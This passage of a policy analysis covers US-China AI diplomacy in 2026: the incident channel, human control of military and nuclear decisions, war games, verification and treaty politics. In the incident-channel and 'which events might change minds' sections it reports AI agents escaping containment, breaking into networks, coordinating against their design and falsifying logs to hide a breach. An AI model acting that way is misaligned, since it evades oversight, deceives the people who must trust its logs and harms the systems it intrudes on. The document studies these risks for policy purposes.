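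Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that they were less interested in AGI than the Americans were and more interested in using AI throughout the economy, so warnings about misalignment and loss of control seemed abstract to them. The Soviets were similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan.

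Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever so indifferent to AGI. He thinks China is behind because it can't keep up, not because it chose a different goal. Americans also fear a trap. Washington came to believe that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and a later agreement on cybersecurity, had put US companies at a disadvantage. According to the newspaper, Beijing had pleaded in both cases that it was behind and won concessions.

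Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyse signs of an attack or recommend a response, provided that a person decided whether to launch. The agreement is therefore narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how some accounts describe it. The two leaders set up no way to check compliance. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

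### Why the talks resumed

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it didn't seem very interested. It changed its mind after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's hacking ability alarmed US and Chinese officials, and before Trump visited Beijing in May they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, said at the time that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

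After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. But suspicion remained. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

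US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange on AI in New York on 20 September. It was part of the two countries' regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This gives the AI dialogue the attention of senior officials, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could more easily disrupt the dialogue.

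### What the two sides put in writing in September

Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced the most detailed commitments so far. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same outcomes in its own statement. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

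The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using its own. The difference is harmless, but it is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one side has described.

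They also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not drift towards global governance. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Bessent suggested that the two countries might cooperate more easily on some subjects, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or other non-state groups. Both countries could work on these problems without slowing their own AI development.

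### How would an incident channel work?

Recent accidents have made the need for a channel between Washington and Beijing clearer. According to the US broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face breach and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

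Setting up a phone line is easier than preparing to use it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

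Suppose an agent escapes from an American lab and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network:

1. The lab notices the escape and reports it to the US government.
2. US officials decide whether it is serious enough to tell China.
3. Technical staff send their Chinese counterparts the time of the escape, the systems affected and advice on stopping the agent.
4. Chinese officials warn the hospital and compare the message with what they can see on its network.
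5. If the agent has reached something like nuclear command systems, both countries' leaders hear about it quickly.

The first step is the most likely to fail, because a company may not know that its agent has escaped or may not want to admit it. Reporting deadlines also matter. A California law passed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 15-day deadline would be too slow to help prevent a crisis between two nuclear powers, though it might be reasonable for a regulator studying accidents.

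The fourth step is difficult because a government that launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. The lab's logs would be some evidence, but the Hugging Face agents showed that logs can be false. Specific help stopping the intrusion would probably be more convincing than an assurance that nobody intended it.

The two sides would also have to set a threshold for sending a warning. Officials will stop paying attention to the messages if it is too low, and the warning may never come if it is too high. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use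 AI. Governments have much less reason to report the attacks, since they may have ordered them.

Some Chinese commentators want a fairly demanding incident-reporting system. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says China and the United States should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and the consequences for failing to report, which would make reporting obligatory. The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks California could build trust with China while the federal government moves more slowly.

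Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are bad, but only if it protects sensitive information. A full report on an escaped agent might reveal what the model can do and how its developer secures it. A rival would also learn very little about a takeoff from the channel, because a lab could automate most of its research without breaking into anyone's systems and would then have no incident to report.

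### What came out of Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump said the two countries would adopt some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

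VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention military AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but China has not publicly committed to it.

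Bessent's two statements also differ in scope. The first covers any military decision made by AI, while the second covers only major actions, a term he didn't define. Being "involved" could mean very little. An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours. If a person only had to approve the start of an operation, AI could choose all the targets after that. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how human control would work or who would monitor it.

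Both armed forces have reasons to keep the promise vague. In September US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. Liao supports the understanding but thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear rules reserve particular decisions for people. US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would protect human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

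The table separates what the two governments have published from what officials have only described.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To start talks on AI | Leaders' authorisation |
| Geneva, 2024 | Nothing announced | Talks between officials |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Published statement, no verification |
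| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a formal AI dialogue | Confirmed by China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Published separately by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made by AI | Described by Bessent, with no published text |

The next session of the dialogue was supposed to settle some of the missing details. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News gave the session's date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or produced anything. They may have met privately, but they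 have not published a definition of an incident or said that the channel is working.

Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Gilad Abiri suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

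### Does either government want to slow down?

Trump's position softened somewhat during the autumn, but not on the pace of development. In September he asked US companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China. Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After agreeing to the incident channel, he was still reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken US leadership.

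In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful watching, and he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent likewise said that staying ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

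China talks more about safety but has not accepted a slowdown either. Xi says people should develop AI for good and always keep it under control, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

Beijing's view of the danger seems to have changed since Geneva. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The party wouldn't normally let *Qiushi* publish a view it considered absurd, so the essay makes it harder to argue that China's leaders see loss of control as a purely American worry. But the essay isn't a government commitment, and they could still conclude that the US should slow down first.

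Some members of the US Congress want much more than guardrails. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who helped propose MAIM and who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior AI. Ansari is only one representative, and Congress would still have to pass a bill, which Trump could veto.

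### UN talks and military AI summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on them, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The expert group working under the convention had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a result that nearly every other country supports.

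A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced voluntary principles, with less support from the major powers each time. The US and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. China didn't endorse the more detailed document agreed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the US and China did not.

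Even a strong treaty from either process would do little about a rapid takeoff. Both deal with how armed forces use AI, particularly in choosing and attacking targets, whereas an intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a company, with civilian researchers and their models. A rule that a soldier must approve every strike could save many lives in war. But it wouldn't restrict the company's training runs, its chips or the research that its AI systems do, so a state could obey it completely while building superintelligence.

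## What would governments and armed forces need to see before accepting limits?

A cap on advanced AI would constrain armed forces more today than it would have a few years ago, because they now use commercial models in combat. In the war that the US and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, US forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, so generals might well see a cap on such models as a limit on what their forces can do.

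One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. An error like this is a good reason to restrict how commanders use AI, but a weaker reason to stop improving it, since commanders might conclude that they need a better model.

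### What would armed forces give up?

By July 2025 every US intelligence agency was using language models from the leading labs, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. That month the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to experiment with AI agents. Anthropic had adapted Claude for secret work because the public version might refuse to read documents with classified markings. Models adapted for secret work usually run on secure servers with no connection to the public internet. Agencies that built their own software around the models often fell far behind the latest public versions, which suggests they couldn't easily do without the labs.

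A pause that let people keep using existing models would leave these tools in place but cancel the upgrades that armed forces' plans depend on. China's plans depend on AI too. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which China aims to have basically modernised by 2035. Qi Haotian describes this goal in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. Qi expects neither China nor the US to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative, and warns that both could "win the race but lose security".

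Armed forces accept limits they administer themselves. Qi cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A treaty would differ mainly in letting a rival check compliance.

### Which exemptions would they ask for?

Military planners would probably seek exemptions to make a treaty less burdensome. Each exemption has a reasonable justification but would make cheating easier.

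| Exemption | Why armed forces would want it | How it would weaken verification |
|---|---|---|
| Classified data centres | Inspectors might learn war plans or weaknesses | Nobody could account for all the chips |
| Narrow systems, such as target recognition | They add little to the risk of a takeoff | Inspectors would have to judge whether a secret system was really narrow |
| Cyber defence | Attacks would continue during a pause | A model that is good at finding flaws in code may also be good at AI research |
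| Existing models in military use | Operations already depend on them | Military planning and AI research can look alike from outside |

The exemption for classified data centres is probably the most damaging. Exempting 1% of a country's chips would leave as much computing power unchecked as losing track of 1% of them. States could limit the damage by capping the number of chips at exempt sites and letting inspectors count the chips as they arrive, even if the inspectors never learned what they were used for. States could also require sealed audits, if those became trustworthy enough.

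Narrow systems are easier to accommodate. Many image-recognition models take far less computation to train than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval, so they wouldn't need an exemption. Cyber defence is much harder to accommodate, because the skills that let a model repair a large program also help it write training code, and an armed force wouldn't want to show a rival how good its model was.

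### Why planners would keep a programme in reserve

Armed forces have usually insisted on protection in case an arms control treaty fails. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the partial test ban conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better monitoring of other countries. President Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. While the Senate was considering New START in 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

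The equivalent for AI would be to keep research teams together and chips in working order. The researchers could work on safety or narrow systems during a pause, then return to frontier work if the agreement collapsed. This would make a government less afraid to sign, because it could respond quickly if its rival cheated. In Gan's model, the agreement ended much sooner when restarting was slow.

The same team could also start a violation. Suppose a violator needs 12 months to reach a dangerous capability, while the other side needs one month to confirm an alarm, two to decide what to do, and three to restart and catch up. Inspectors then have six months to discover the violation. If a reserve programme cuts the time to restart and catch up to one month, they have eight. But if both countries keep such programmes and the violator's breakout time falls to nine months, inspectors have only five.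 A reserve is useful only if it speeds up the response more than it speeds up cheating, so an agreement would probably have to set the size of each side's reserve.

### Is the danger real, and does the rival think so?

A government that fears losing control of AI may still race if it thinks its rival doesn't share the fear. Abraham and colleagues at RAND conclude from their model that incentives will favour acceleration until states can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. For the risks to be common knowledge, each side must know that the danger is real, that the other side knows this, and that the other side knows it knows.

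The US and China are some way from that. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu contrasts an American approach centred on ever more capable models with a Chinese one that spreads AI through industry and public services. On this view, the US is creating most of the danger. The Los Angeles Times expects China to make this argument in negotiations and ask why anyone else should be responsible for stopping a race that only American companies are running.

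Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the newspaper that people in the US are so convinced of AGI's importance that they wonder whether China's focus on applications hides a secret AGI programme in the mountains. Even a sincere statement from China that it isn't racing to build AGI might therefore reassure nobody.

Unofficial contacts are more encouraging. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. These experts don't make the decisions, but they could help make evidence of danger more credible. A suspicious government would probably trust such evidence more if its own scientists could reproduce it on its own models.

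### Which events might change minds?

Claude Mythos Preview revived US interest in talks with China within weeks, but the reaction in China shows why a frightening model won't necessarily lead to restraint. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top labs had been complaining about their shortage of computing power, and some said they might never catch up. A government whose labs are behind might want limits, but it might also spend more on chips or try harder to copy American models. Both governments could also see a model that is very good at hacking as a weapon they need.

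The Hugging Face breach in July better demonstrated the danger that both countries share, because nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but they found a way to coordinate, according to Chan and colleagues. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment, according to CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*.

These incidents contributed to OpenAI's pauses and strengthened the case for the US-China incident channel, but neither government accepted a limit on capability. The harm was modest, and a company could respond by fixing the specific fault. An accident that did serious damage in both countries, and whose cause both could confirm, would be harder to treat as one company's engineering problem.

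RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that events could force leaders to act this decade, and that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look obvious afterwards. But bad ideas, such as a hasty attack on a rival's data centres, can also come to look obvious.

### What did officials choose in war games?

RAND has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. The published accounts cover only a small share of the games, but they are some of the best available evidence about how officials might react to a disaster.

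*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that began in spring 2025. In each two-hour game, players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

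Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

What the players wanted depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. They didn't think the US could do both. A mistake about the cause could turn a potential partner into an enemy within days, so governments may need to be able to trace an AI attack in order to cooperate as well as to defend themselves.

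All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Although the scenario was about losing control of AI, at least some players in every game argued that the US would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans for developing it quickly. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list don't include a halt to AI development.

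*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games about a race to AGI. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a leading US company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for the labs. But those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures, which would leave little time to negotiate.

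*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published set of games, which consisted of ten games with 119 participants in total. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. One of the main issues was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help under either approach.

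European officials are rehearsing too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. RAND has also begun playing Breakwater, a game about when the US or China might attack the other's AI industry (RAND, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

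These games are better evidence of what officials would ask than of what they would do. The players lost nothing by being wrong, and RAND chose most of them for their knowledge of AI or national security. The American games show what US players think China would do, which could be quite different from what Chinese leaders would decide. The Robot Insurgency players also received confirmation of the cause after a week, which a real president might never get.

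### How good would verification have to be?

Governments have accepted arms control treaties without being certain that their rivals were complying. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that "effective verification" of the INF Treaty meant that the US could detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of smaller violations before these posed an immediate risk.

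The INF Treaty could meet this standard even if inspectors overlooked a few missiles, because the US could have responded with its existing nuclear forces.

Military significance is much harder to define for AI. One forbidden training run might produce a slightly better translator, while another might produce a system that could automate AI research, and even the violator might not know which to expect. States would probably have to use stand-ins, such as a number of unexplained chips or an amount of training, and treat anything above them as significant. Minor accounting errors would cause crises if these thresholds were too low, and a serious project could stay under them if they were too high. Baker's addition would matter a great deal because many small undeclared clusters could add up to a large one.

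The response would also have to keep the violator from benefiting. If the violation were slow, a reserve programme that could quickly match it might be enough. But if a project were on the edge of an intelligence explosion, the other side would have to stop it, and inspections designed for slow violations could detect it too late. Defence ministries would therefore need an estimate of breakout time before they could judge whether the inspections were adequate.

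China would apply the same standard to the US, and the Chinese armed forces might find the necessary openness even less acceptable. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, also writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says nuclear and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. Sun recommends cooperating first on less sensitive risks and, in military matters, building on existing principles without rushing into detailed talks. This would be a reasonable way to build trust, but it would leave the military data centres until last.

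### No lasting disadvantage

Each government would want to know how it would compare with its rivals when an agreement ended. The main US fear is that China would use a pause to catch up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the US to extend its lead, partly to gain time to manage the risks and partly for more leverage in negotiations. They also say that no policy should systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries.

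China fears the opposite, that a freeze would keep it permanently in second place. Xiao criticises Washington for framing export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as national security matters, and wants it to stop treating China exclusively as a strategic rival in AI. Beijing would probably ask for some relief from chip controls. Granting it would conflict directly with the advice from Fist and colleagues, because the controls help preserve the American lead.

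One possible compromise is for the US to sell China more chips on condition that they go only into monitored data centres. China would gain computing power, and inspectors would know where the chips were. But the US would lose part of its advantage, and many members of Congress would see the deal as rewarding China for accepting inspections.

Chinese conditions might also extend to nuclear weapons. Qi worries that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Qi suggests that mutual pledges not to use nuclear weapons first could make this less likely. China has had such a policy since 1964, but the US has always declined to adopt one.

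Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. The US plans a large missile defence system called Golden Dome, while China continues to expand its arsenal. Yet Perry World House thinks agreements about AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to also endorse the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the countries would have to agree on which uses were too dangerous.

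### Protected secrets

Even talks about safety can reveal how to build more capable AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of how well a model hacks can also help train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers with too few chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recommends judging each kind of joint research by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the partner a chance to cause harm. Verification research seems suitable for cooperation, because both sides need to trust the result and neither has to share a model.

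China would have a particular reason to protect its chip records, since they might expose how some chips got past US export controls. Chinese companies would be foolish to declare their chips honestly if doing so led to new sanctions or prosecutions. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips that owners declared at the start. American officials would dislike rewarding smugglers, but without an amnesty, the chips that inspectors most needed to find would be the most likely to stay hidden.

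### When a security agency asks for a pause

Security agencies already seek restraint when AI research threatens something they care about. In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography. The NSA wanted only tightly defined teams to do this work, in close coordination with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

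The NSA is considering much stronger measures, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). The agency might require security clearances for researchers, limit how well commercial models can find weaknesses in codes, and demand to see important findings first. Google had also nearly halted its cryptography research in November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

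OpenAI and Anthropic responded publicly on 5 December, saying they had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they warned that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The security expert Christopher Soghoian also expects the NSA's effort to fail, because foreign companies could do the research that American ones gave up.

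The episode suggests that a government can restrain a few leading labs quickly, without a treaty or a new law. But it is a poor model for restraint between rivals, because secrecy was part of the request. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that its users now had to trust the labs not to hide attacks from them. China's government has far more reason to be suspicious, and might regard a pause in which the NSA saw every discovery first as a programme to break Chinese codes.

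The NSA did help other countries on 2 December, when it publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The labs say this warning referred to their findings. Anyone could act on it, including China. Such a warning gives a rival some protection without revealing how the attack works, and the two governments could exchange similar warnings through their incident channel.

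### Can governments control their own companies?

A government can't credibly promise to limit research it doesn't know about. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the evidence of an intelligence explosion would exist only inside AI companies, which use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in AI research or don't say what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues want regular reports to governments and outside auditors on how much research AI performs, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies oversee their internal systems.

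With this information, a US president could tell China with more confidence what American labs were doing. The NSA's request shows that informal pressure can work, but a company might refuse a longer pause that threatened its business, and a court might side with it. A binding agreement would therefore need a domestic law behind it.

China's government has stronger powers over its companies, though the US may doubt how it uses them. The Los Angeles Times reported that in April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, but didn't accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. If Beijing hadn't approved them, it either couldn't stop them or chose not to, and neither explanation would reassure a country considering a treaty.

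Even willing governments need officials who can carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests, and authorise next steps. Without these abilities, a summit produces "a channel rather than a process". This is a particular problem for the US, where many senior officials may change every four years.

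### Exit and enforcement

No major power is likely to accept limits it can't leave. Nuclear treaties usually let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The notice period was six months under the INF Treaty and three under New START. In AI, six months is about as long as the American lead over China. Armed forces would want a short notice period in case the other side cheated, but that would also help a state planning to break out.

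The London Naval Treaty of 1930 offered its members an alternative to withdrawing. If a country outside the limits built enough warships to threaten Britain, the US or Japan, the threatened country could exceed its own limits after telling the others by how much and why. The other two could then increase their fleets in proportion. An AI agreement could likewise let members resume some research in response to a confirmed violation or a country outside the agreement that was catching up. The rest of the agreement, including inspections, would stay in force. But each increase could be used to justify another, especially if AI research was moving quickly.

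Governments would also want to know that others would punish a violation. Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would cause enormous damage or restart the race. Planners would probably have more confidence in a series of smaller steps that leaders had approved in advance, such as closer inspections, a halt to chip deliveries and then a limited return to research. China would need protection against American misuse of this system, because after Iraq it could reasonably fear that the US would use a disputed inspection as an excuse to attack. Requiring a joint technical finding before any punishment would help, provided neither side could delay the finding indefinitely.

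### Who has to approve at home?

A US president can sign a treaty, but the US can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present approve. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since 1967. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and New START by 71 to 26. But in 1999 it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests, with 48 senators in favour. Opponents argued that inspectors might miss small tests and that the US might need to test its own weapons again. An AI treaty would face similar objections.

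A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress approved the 1972 limits on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses. The 2015 Iran deal was a political commitment that never went to the Senate as a treaty, which made it quicker to conclude but also easy for Donald Trump to abandon in 2018. If China were giving up years of AI development, it would have good reason to ask for something more durable.

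In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand. That makes approval much more predictable for Xi than for a US president. It also makes the commitment harder for outsiders to judge, because there is little public debate to show who opposes it or what might cause China to withdraw.

### Preparing before the conditions exist

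These conditions are unlikely to be met at the same time, and a rapid takeoff might leave only months to act on them. Planners can prepare for an agreement without deciding that they want one. A RAND paper summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) assumes that keeping open the option of future engagement with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for preserving it. Armed forces routinely plan for wars they don't expect to fight, so this kind of preparation is easier to defend in Washington than an appeal for cooperation now.

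*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a goal that both those who want to race and those who want restraint could support. It argues that humanity needs a way of living with AI that leaves people in meaningful control of their future, and enough stability between rival states to give people time to build it. Control and stability depend on each other, because a country at war won't take much care over its AI, and an AI that nobody controls would threaten any peace.

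The argument has attracted some interest in China. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduces a translation from Fudan University and highlights the claim that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This shared aim is a promising basis for talks because it appeals to each government's wish to remain in charge. But a government could also use it to justify racing if it saw its rival as the greatest threat to its independence.

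Common interests alone won't produce an agreement. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that the United States and China both want to avoid an accidental war and that neither can manage the misuse of AGI alone, but that cooperation will need deliberate, carefully calibrated diplomacy. It proposes starting by building on existing talks, including the 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons.

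Fist and colleagues suggest preparing only measures that are cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. These include research on verification and giving governments a better view of what happens inside the labs. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. In case it becomes necessary, they want the US to define in advance how much automated research is too risky, so that companies would know when to move people and chips to safer work.
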